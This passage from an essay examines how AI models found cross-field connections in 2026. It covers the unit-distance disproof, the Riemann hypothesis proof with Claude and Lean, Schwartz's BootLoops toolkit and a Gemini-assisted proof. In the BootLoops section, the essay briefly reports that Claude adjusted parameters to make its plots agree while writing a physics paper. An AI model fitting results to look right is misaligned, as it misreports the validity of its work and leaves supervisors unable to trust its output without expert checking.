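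The analogy method's mappings were not clearly better than the baselines'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored how meaningful each mapping was, including those it could reconstruct from the baselines' solutions. For two of the three models, the cross-domain baseline scored higher than the analogy method (8.3 against 7.8, and 8.3 against 7.7). These scores are weak evidence, because the people who checked them did not agree with each other. The clearer difference was that the analogy method chose more distant fields.

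Simpler ways of pushing a model away from its usual answers also work to some extent. Artiles and colleagues got far more variety from Claude by asking for all their combinations in one call. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers. Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, tested 25 prompts on design problems, including some that tell a model to sort its ideas into categories and then find ideas outside them. Simple prompts made the ideas more original, although different models still produced similar ones. Shen and colleagues did not compare their method with any prompt of this kind.

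A direct test would keep the source field and prompt length the same but scramble the mapping, so that the earthquake corresponds to the brain tissue and the seismic wave to the neurons. If the scrambled analogies produced ideas that were just as varied and worked just as often, the correct mapping would not be improving the ideas.

The Princeton experiment gives some reason to expect that the mapping affects quality. Ideas that transferred a function or mechanism from the source were more useful than those that copied its appearance. On a five-point scale from pure appearance to pure structure, each extra point was associated with a 0.21 gain in usefulness for people's ideas and a 0.06 gain for the models'. But the study's first author scored all the ideas on that scale, and nearly all the models' ideas were at the structural end, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much a poor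 mapping would reduce their usefulness.

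## Have machines solved open problems with tools from another field?

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models that had read nearly everything had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much medicine would notice two facts that together suggested a cure. Don Swanson had connected fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome in roughly this way, after reading far less.

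Patel got several answers over the next two years. Amodei said that the models knew a great deal but might not yet have the skill to put it together. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people also miss most of the connections between things they know, which fits what Gick and Holyoak found with the fortress story. Gwern Branwen pointed out in "LLM Daydreaming" (2025) that a person's mind wanders between tasks and occasionally finds a link, while a model does nothing until someone asks it a question. Gwern proposed a program that repeatedly picks two concepts at random, has one model look for links between them and another reject the dull links, and stores the rest. Almost no pair would produce a useful link, so the program would be expensive to run.

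If the models failed because they lacked skill, better ones should start joining distant ideas when someone gives them a suitable problem. If they failed because they lacked idle time, they should keep failing until someone builds Gwern's program. In 2026 models helped settle two famous problems in mathematics, both chosen by a person.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from a square grid by choosing a spacing shorter than one unit.

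In a grid of n points with spacing 1, there are 12 arrows of length 5 from a point to other grid points: (5, 0), (3, 4), (4, 3) and these three rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Every point far from the edge therefore has 12 others at distance 5. Counting 12 for each point counts every pair twice, so the grid has about 6n pairs at distance 5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 makes that distance 1. There are 36 arrows of length 65, which give about 18n pairs in the same way.

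The reason lies in the *Gaussian integers*, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. An arrow (a, b) corresponds to a + bi. Among these numbers 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). A number of length 5 needs two of these factors, so there are three choices:

- (2 + i)² = 3 + 4i
- (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5
- (2 − i)² = 3 − 4i

Turning each by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° gives the 12 arrows. The prime 13 also splits, into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), which gives three more choices, so length 65 has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 arrows.

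The next prime that splits is 17. Including it raises the number of arrows to 108, but their length is now 1,105, and they still have to fit inside the grid. Because the length grows so much faster than the number of arrows, Erdős's best grids have only about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this is true even for the best possible arrangements. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

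On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The difference is in growth rate, and it involves values of n too large to draw. If C is about 0.7, a rough estimate for Erdős's grids, the grids stay ahead until log log n reaches 50, when n has about 2 × 10²¹ digits.

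### Replacing the Gaussian integers

Mathematicians who checked the result wrote a simplified proof and reflections on it. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain that the model kept the idea behind Erdős's grid but used larger *number fields*. A number field consists of the fractions, one or more roots of polynomials, and every number that can be made from these by arithmetic. Its *degree* is the number of fractions needed to specify one member. The field behind the Gaussian integers has degree 2, because specifying a + bi takes two fractions, a and b. Adding √2 to that field raises the degree to 4.

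A field of the kind the model used, with degree 2f, can be placed in the plane in f different ways. A simpler example is arithmetic with √2, which still works if −√2 replaces √2 everywhere. This replacement turns 99 − 70√2, which is about 0.005, into 99 + 70√2, which is about 198. The construction takes the field's whole numbers, divides them by a fixed number, keeps the results that stay below a fixed size in all f placements, and plots them in just one placement. Without the size limit, infinitely many points would crowd into every part of the plane.

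Two of these points are one unit apart when their difference has length 1, and splitting primes supply such differences. For example, 5 splits in the Gaussian integers as (2 + i)(2 − i), and the quotient (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 has length 1. In a field of degree 2f, a well-chosen prime splits into f pairs of factors instead of one pair, and two choices for each pair already give 2^f combinations.

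Both the number of points and the number of pairs then grow exponentially with f, so the number of pairs is a fixed power of the number of points. If there are 100^f points and 107^f pairs, for example, that power is log 107 / log 100, or about 1.015, however large f becomes.

Two things can reduce this gain. The field's whole numbers may be spread so thinly that few fit under the size limit, and the spacing depends on the field's *discriminant*. Also, a combination of prime factors doesn't always correspond to an actual number. The combinations fall into classes, and only the ratio of two combinations in the same class is certain to be a number. The discriminant limits how many classes there can be. So the model needed an infinite sequence of fields of increasing degree, whose discriminants stay small for their degree and in which the same prime always splits completely.

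*Class field towers* supply such a sequence. Each field in a tower extends the one before without adding a new prime to the discriminant. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that some towers never end.

In Alon and colleagues' example, only the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 may divide the discriminant, and 101 must split in every field. The symmetries of the tower form a group with 5 generators and at most 6 relations. A finite group of this type with 5 generators needs more than 5²/4 = 6.25 relations, so this group is infinite and the tower never ends. The *root discriminant*, which adjusts the discriminant for the degree, never exceeds 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 510,510. Their exponent is only 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ because they chose their numbers for simplicity, but any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture.

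The proof therefore uses both an analogy and a combination. The step from Gaussian integers to larger fields is a near analogy, in which splitting primes, whole numbers and differences of length 1 all keep their roles. The combination is the use of class field towers, an existing tool from algebraic number theory that resembles nothing in Erdős's problem but meets a requirement the analogy created.

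### Why mathematicians had missed it

Much of the material was already in print. Number theorists had used infinite class field towers since the 1980s to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. The argument about classes resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007, and a 2021 paper by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna contains a stronger version of the tower than the proof needs. Using number fields to look for a counterexample wasn't entirely new either. The new step was to let the degree of the fields grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

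Sawin explains that this step was hard to see because the natural generalisation of Erdős's grid gives no hint of it. That generalisation fixes one larger field and takes more and more of its points, which gives exactly Erdős's bound whatever the field. Someone who tried a few fields would have found no sign that a higher degree helped. Jacob Tsimerman, another number theorist, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it a frightening approach that often fails.

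Most experts also believed the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, says a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture despite Erdős's opinion, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to recognise that the necessary fields exist. Few people meet all of those conditions. Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, says the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. Early on, the model wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

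The mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to estimate the difficulty of the proof by asking how few hints an expert would need to find it. His hints were to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction and, at Sawin's suggestion, to try fields of growing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers thought this list was fairly short, and guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood likewise believes that the experts who wrote the remarks could have found a counterexample themselves if asked to look for one. Similarly, most of Gick and Holyoak's students could use the fortress story once the experimenters hinted at it.

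So the tools came from another field, but the model seems to have succeeded where these experts had not because it persisted with an approach they thought unpromising. The proof was easy to check by the standards of famous problems, because the simplified argument takes only a few pages. The model wrote the original proof in a single attempt, but OpenAI had given it a whole collection of Erdős's problems. Wood points out that a success like this leaves out all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Similarly, Daniel Litt says that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity, while the best autonomous results had come from running models through entire lists.

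The transfer also has limits, as Sawin found when he tried to extend the method. One related problem asks for the *smallest* number of different distances among n points. There, each small prime p improves the count by a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, or 1.2 for a prime of size 5. These gains are too small to offset the loss from the discriminant. He met a similar obstacle with unit distances in three dimensions.

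Gowers had misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample. He could imagine a program finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. A proof of a famous conjecture would be harder to explain that way.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Such a proof arrived six months later. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 455,052,511 primes below 10 billion, and the standard estimating formula overestimates this count by only about 3,100. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit. For 10 billion, that square root is 100,000.

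The hypothesis itself is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

whose value at s = 2 is the π²/6 that Euler found with his infinite polynomial. The formula above works only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to other complex numbers. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, Riemann conjectured that every zero has real part ½.

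Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon. In May 2026, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported that hardly anyone was working on the problem. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, recounts what the mathematician Terence Tao said that year. In March, Tao expected a proof to require either a new kind of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, he said the problem was still beyond AI's reach and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

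In August, Anthropic asked its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it found a new result related to the zeros of the zeta function and offered to write it up. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

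On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", the weaker claim that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but that this one connected old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas."

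The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

### An analogy with a missing part

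The proof's central analogy comes from a version of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians have long studied, in which polynomials replace whole numbers and polynomials that cannot be factored replace primes. André Weil proved that version for curves in the 1940s, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary method for many cases.

Stepanov's method proves an upper limit on how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. It builds a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as (x − 2)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 2. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated m times, there are at most D/m solutions. For example, if D = 1,000 and m = 20, there are at most 50 solutions.

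This is difficult to transfer because multiplicity depends on derivatives, and whole numbers have none. Here the Structure-Mapping Engine would copy the unmatched item to the other field and create a placeholder for it. Someone would still have to find out whether the placeholder stands for anything and, if so, what.

According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), Alpöge set out to transfer Stepanov's method and credited Claude with a decisive choice. In the transferred method, a chain of *theta lifts* takes the place of multiplicity. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift in the chain corresponds to some extra multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million.

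The rest of the argument runs as follows, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and to a later paper by the company Axiom Math:

1. The chain of lifts produces a determinant, a single number computed from a square table of numbers. The proof bounds it from above and from below.
2. The largest terms in the two bounds agree. Cancelling them leaves a limit on how far a certain sum over the primes can stray in one direction. The limit is barely larger than √x.
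3. A zero with real part greater than ½ would break this limit. If its real part were 0.6, it would add a wave to the sum with a height of about x^0.6. At x = 10²⁰ the wave would be around 10¹² high, while √x is 10¹⁰. Because the wave swings both ways for ever, a limit in one direction is enough to rule it out.
4. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½. Since there are none to the right of it, there are none to the left.

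The first two steps are the difficult ones. They also use Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, both from algebraic number theory. Mathematicians already understood the last two steps well.

This division of labour differs from that in the unit-distance case. Alpöge supplied the source and the general plan, so Claude did not have to find the analogy. Claude contributed by completing the mapping, which required knowledge of many technical subjects at once, including some that Alpöge had not mastered.

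Nine days after the release, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) proved the corresponding statement for an infinite family of other number fields. The proof uses the same method, with three published theorems added.

### Counting the fields in a proof

Zador compares the search for a proof with the search done by Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by looking further ahead than any person could. Zador argues that a mathematical search must be wide as well as deep, and that only an AI trained on every field can cover all of it. The comparison probably understates the role of judgement, because a model with so many possible paths needs some sense of which ones are promising.

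Zador measured the breadth of five proofs, using versions written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Two were found with AI, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. People found the other three, which prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. With Claude's help, Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned each proof file to a field based on the names it contained.

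The Riemann proof ranked first on both of Zador's measures. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined two different fields. If the steps were divided evenly among 12 fields and linked at random, about 92% of the links would cross between fields. So steps in the proof mostly rest on others in the same field, as one would expect of a proof built from large blocks of existing theory.

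Zador warns that the analysis was automatic, that he is not a mathematician, and that he sorted the Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs more roughly than the others. Five proofs are too few to separate the effect of AI from that of the problem, since a harder theorem may need more theory no matter who proves it. The figures may also depend on the version of the proof. A formal proof has to include any background the shared library lacks, and people have already shortened this one to a small fraction of its original length. A proof can also use many fields without connecting them in a new way.

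Of the two outcomes Tao expected in March, the evidence so far favours the new connection. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

### A proof that came before its explanation

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, then certified it as correct.

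Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed too.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Mathlib's contributors had written the statement of the Riemann hypothesis years earlier, and Fukui describes a flaw they had to deal with. The zeta function is undefined at s = 1, but Lean assigns it a value there, and an early version of the statement included that point. If the value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. The value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

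Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. A 265-page guide that the number theorist Rubinstein wrote with the help of several AI models reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out the proof of a crucial arithmetic bound. According to UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?*, Tao initially said that digesting the proof would take time and that a human collaborator could help. Three mathematicians, including Sawin, have proposed a large open collaboration to produce a version that people can read.

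This gap matters for the history of the discovery because nobody can yet say which of the proof's many ingredients were essential. The chain of lifts may be the key idea, or a later simplification may replace it. The simplified proof of the unit-distance result already omits some of the model's original steps.

Alpöge's proof may eventually be compared with one that people found alone. On the day he announced it, Ravi Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) released Alessandro Masullo's draft of a separate proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months and thought it looked good so far. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself considers the 940-page manuscript far from ready. If the proof holds, it will show that the result could be reached another way, as Wallace showed that natural selection could be reached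 without Darwin's breeding analogy.

### What changed after 2025

Formally checking a proof now takes much less time. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998, but the formal check was not complete until 2014. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard began a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude finished a formal proof of the theorem in September 2026, after 11 days. MOOSE-Chem's step-by-step search for hypotheses works only with a test that separates good steps from bad ones, which scientists working on open problems seldom have. In mathematics, Lean can now test whether each step is valid, but not whether it is worth taking.

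Easy checking cannot be the whole explanation, because the model that solved the unit-distance problem wrote its proof in one attempt and people checked it. Greater skill explains more, as Amodei's answer to Patel implied. In August Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but by November it could, with Alpöge's guidance and an analogy mathematicians had known for decades.

Gwern's explanation remains largely untested, since both results began with a question a person asked. Claude's August by-product is the closest to a discovery nobody requested, but it also came out of an attempt at a problem someone had set.

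## Can machines carry existing methods into fields that lack them?

The unit-distance and Riemann proofs began with famous questions, so it was already clear that an answer would matter. A program can instead start with a method that works well in one field and look for calculations elsewhere that the method could improve. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, released BootLoops, a toolkit for this, in October 2026.

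Schwartz (2026) argues in *BootLoops* that exact methods exist for many calculations that scientists now only estimate, but these methods often belong to a distant field. For example, phylogeneticists, who work out how species are related, have spent thirty years estimating certain integrals by random sampling. Particle physicists have programs that can help calculate integrals of this kind exactly. Hardly anyone knows both fields, but language models have been trained on texts about both.

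### The model and the programs

Schwartz chooses the targets and sets the standards. Anthropic's model Claude looks for calculations in one field that have the same form as calculations in another, plans the work, and runs the programs. The programs calculate every number and formula, so Claude guesses none of them.

An earlier project shows why this division helps. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes supervising Claude while it wrote a theoretical physics paper. The work took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. But Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots agree, and Schwartz found that judging the accuracy of its work required an expert in the subject.

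Claude also writes most of the programs. For the particle physics alone it wrote roughly a hundred, some of them implementing methods that had previously existed only in papers. A bug could still produce a wrong answer, and it is especially hard to notice when a program skips part of a search and then reports that it has found everything. Schwartz's test for this is to plant a solution in the search space and check that the program finds it.

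The collection of programs grows from one problem to the next, and other language models can use it too. Claude itself does not learn in the process, because its weights stay fixed.

### Coins and colliding particles

Physicists predict how particles scatter by drawing diagrams and calculating a Feynman integral for each one. The expression inside the integral contains one factor for every internal line of the diagram, raised to a whole-number power. Thousands or even millions of these integrals may differ only in their powers. Integration by parts relates them to each other, so physicists calculate a few *master integrals* and get the rest by algebra.

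A simplified version has just one factor:

J(a) = ∫ dk / (k² + m²)^a, with k running from −∞ to ∞

The expression k/(k² + m²)^a is zero at both ends of this range, so the integral of its derivative is also zero. Working out the derivative turns that fact into a relation:

J(a + 1) = (2a − 1)/(2am²) × J(a)

Anyone who knows that J(1) = π/m can therefore find J(2) = π/(2m³), and then every higher power.

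Statisticians meet similar integrals when they compare hypotheses about counts. The *evidence* for a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over whatever the hypothesis leaves open. Suppose a coin lands heads twice and tails three times, in a particular order. If the coin is fair, the probability is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. If its chance of heads, θ, could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the probability is

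∫ θ²(1 − θ)³ dθ, with θ running from 0 to 1

Let I(a, b) stand for the integral of θ^a (1 − θ)^b over that range. When a and b are at least 1, θ^a (1 − θ)^b is zero at both ends, so the integral of its derivative is again zero. This gives

a × I(a − 1, b) = b × I(a, b − 1)

Each use of the relation lowers the power of θ by one and raises the power of 1 − θ by one:

I(2, 3) = 2/4 × I(1, 4) = 2/4 × 1/5 × I(0, 5) = 2/4 × 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/60

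The data are therefore about 1.9 times as probable if the coin is fair. Eight heads in ten tosses would favour the unknown bias by a factor of about 2.1.

| Particle physics (source) | Statistics (target) |
|---|---|
| a factor for each internal line | the probability of each possible outcome |
| the power of the factor | the number of times the outcome occurred |
| relations between integrals with different powers | relations between evidences for different counts |
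| master integrals | evidences for a few simple sets of data |

This is a formal analogy in Hesse's sense, since heads and tails have nothing else in common with particles. The relations depend only on the form of the expression inside the integral, so the physicists' method must work on any statistical model with this form. No experiment is needed to confirm this, whereas Franklin's inference about lightning needed one.

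### Family trees

The coin problem doesn't require the method from particle physics, because mathematicians have known a formula for I(a, b) for centuries. The method is useful when there is no simple formula, as in phylogenetics, where a hypothesis is a family tree, the data are matching stretches of DNA from several species, and the unknowns are the lengths of the tree's branches.

In the simplest model of how DNA changes, a base (one of the four chemical letters) is equally likely to turn into any of the other three. For a branch of length t, let x = e^(−4t/3). A base is the same at both ends of the branch with probability (1 + 3x)/4, and has turned into a particular different base with probability (1 − x)/4. If the branch lengths follow an exponential distribution with rate 4/3, then x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

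Suppose two species have the same base at two positions and different bases at a third. Taking the first species' DNA as given, the evidence is

∫ ((1 + 3x)/4)² × (1 − x)/4 dx = 9/256, with x running from 0 to 1

The exponents are counts, as they were for the coin. The answer is an exact fraction because every power of x integrates to a fraction.

Four species can be related in three ways, each a tree with five branches, so the integral has five variables. Schwartz worked on this case with the biologists Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis. Annihilator, a program written for Feynman integrals, needed no changes to find the relations between evidences for different counts. Exact fractions can also prove that two trees are tied, which random sampling cannot do.

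It is less clear how much biologists gain. The exact method covers trees of four or five species, and the computation it needs rises steeply with more, while biologists often compare dozens. It also requires a simple model of how DNA changes. For richer models, BootLoops gives proven upper and lower bounds instead of a fraction. In either case, an exact calculation removes sampling error but not the error from using too simple a model.

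Shaowei Lin, Bernd Sturmfels and Zhiqiang Xu saw part of this connection before Claude did. In 2009 they calculated such evidences exactly for small statistical models. Schwartz acknowledges that no single ingredient of BootLoops is new, and presents the contribution as putting the methods into working programs that a language model can run.

### Random walks and ozone

Annihilator also helped settle a question in mathematics. In 1939 G. N. Watson found a formula for an integral that describes a random walk on a cubic lattice, in which a walker keeps hopping to a neighbouring point. His formula applies when the walker hops equally often along all three axes. Mathematicians later found formulas for when two of the rates are equal, but nobody knew whether one existed for when all three differ.

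The known formulas multiply two *complete elliptic integrals*, standard functions that also give the perimeter of an ellipse. Each satisfies a differential equation of order 2, which means that its second derivative can be written in terms of the function and its first derivative. So if f and g are two such functions, every derivative of fg is a combination of fg, f′g, fg′ and f′g′. Because there are only four of these terms, the product must satisfy an equation of order 4 or lower. Schwartz, Noam Elkies and Thomas Grimm proved that the lowest possible order for the general random walk is 5, so no formula of this kind exists. Readers can check the proof's central identity by differentiation, without a language model.

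Another method in the toolkit comes from numerical analysis. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the errors can take over. Take the sequence that starts with 2 and −4, in which each new number is

111 − 1130/p + 3000/(pq)

where p is the latest number and q the one before it. The sequence approaches 6, but an ordinary computer calculation ends up at 100. *Interval arithmetic* attaches a proven limit on the error to every number. Here the limit becomes infinite, which warns the user that the 100 is worthless. BootLoops then repeats the calculation with more digits until it can guarantee the answer.

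Schwartz has applied exact arithmetic to US air pollution rules, which limit ozone to 70 parts per billion. The rules drop the decimals from a monitoring site's three-year figure instead of rounding it, so a site at 70.7 counts as 70 and passes. If the figure were rounded to 71, the site would fail. Repeating this calculation takes no advanced theory, but someone has to think the rounding rule is worth examining.

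### Correct but unremarkable

Claude found connections between the methods in the BootLoops toolkit and ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that many of these connections were technically correct but of little scientific interest at first. Schwartz then worked with specialists to direct BootLoops towards questions that matter in their fields.

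The results are probably dull because the search began with an exact method, whereas a purpose–mechanism search begins with something a person wants to do. A search that starts from an exact method finds calculations the method can do exactly, whether or not anyone is unhappy with the approximate answer. For example, if one family tree is about a thousand times better supported than another, a biologist gains little from knowing the exact ratio.

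The toolkit paper cites 17 companion papers, 11 of them on subjects outside physics. Six of the 11 have a co-author from the relevant field, such as the population geneticist Michael Desai on the spread of mutations. Schwartz is the only author of the other five, which cover clinical trials, Medicare's quality ratings, the ozone rule, disputed authorship and the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book that nobody can read. The co-authors' involvement suggests that some specialists find the questions worthwhile, but co-authors are not independent judges, and Anthropic funded the project. Measuring how often the method succeeds would also require counting the connections that Claude proposed and the specialists rejected.

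Specialists may struggle to keep up with papers produced in this way. *No. 028* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, reports that monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from about 9,900 to about 40,400 in ten years, and that in October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Under that limit, one person would need nine months to post 17 papers.

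### When the question comes first

Specialists can also bring the question and let the model look for a method. In February 2026, David Woodruff and many co-authors, including researchers at Google, published case studies of work with Google's model Gemini. One was about finding the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points, where lines may also meet at extra junctions. If the points are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, two of the sides connect them with a total length of 2, but three lines meeting in the middle need only √3, or about 1.73.

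The conjecture reduced to the claim that, for points at least some fixed distance apart, the network is shortest when every pair is exactly that distance apart, as in an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Gemini suggested a theorem that Mojżesz Kirszbraun published in 1934 in a different branch of mathematics. According to the theorem, if a few points are moved so that no two end up farther apart, every other point in the space can also be moved without increasing any distance.

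The proof now takes a few lines. Moving the given points to the corners of the evenly spaced shape brings no two of them farther apart. Kirszbraun's theorem then provides new positions for the junctions that make no line in the network longer, so the evenly spaced shape has a network at least as short as the original.

The researchers chose the conjecture and checked the argument, while Gemini supplied Kirszbraun's theorem. The match needed no further justification because specialists already wanted the answer. The theorem is also certain to apply when its conditions hold, whereas the analogies behind Shen and colleagues' four biomedical programs could only suggest methods to try.

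### What limits the transfer

Carrying out a method seems to be the smallest obstacle when a program can check the result. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a challenge to AI companies to do a particle physics calculation. Von Hippel, a former physicist, chose a problem that researchers knew how to solve in principle but that would take an enormous amount of computation. Claude solved it within about a month.

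BootLoops has a similarly strict check for Feynman integrals. A proposed formula must agree with a separate calculation to at least 30 digits, at points that Claude did not use to find the formula. Thirty integrals have passed so far, and Schwartz found no earlier solution for fifteen of them. Without such a check, a person still has to catch mistakes like the adjusted plots.

Matching a method to a problem in another field depends on how each field describes its problems. In ResearchBench, models overlooked useful papers from other disciplines because those papers used different terms. Matching is easier when problems are written as mathematics, since an integral keeps its form whether physicists call it a scattering amplitude or statisticians call it a marginal likelihood. Most problems in biology and medicine are not stated as equations, so someone has to describe them well before a program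 can compare them with other problems.

For methods that a program can check, the main limit now seems to be knowing which match matters. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises a twelve-week study in which 936 AI agents, working across 35 laboratories run by people, produced 936 studies. Raters who did not know which studies were the agents' scored them higher than recent preprints by people for rigour, but lower for novelty and significance. Experts often disagree about novelty, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction fits Schwartz's experience. Judging significance requires knowing what specialists have already tried and how precise an answer they need, and they publish only part of that.
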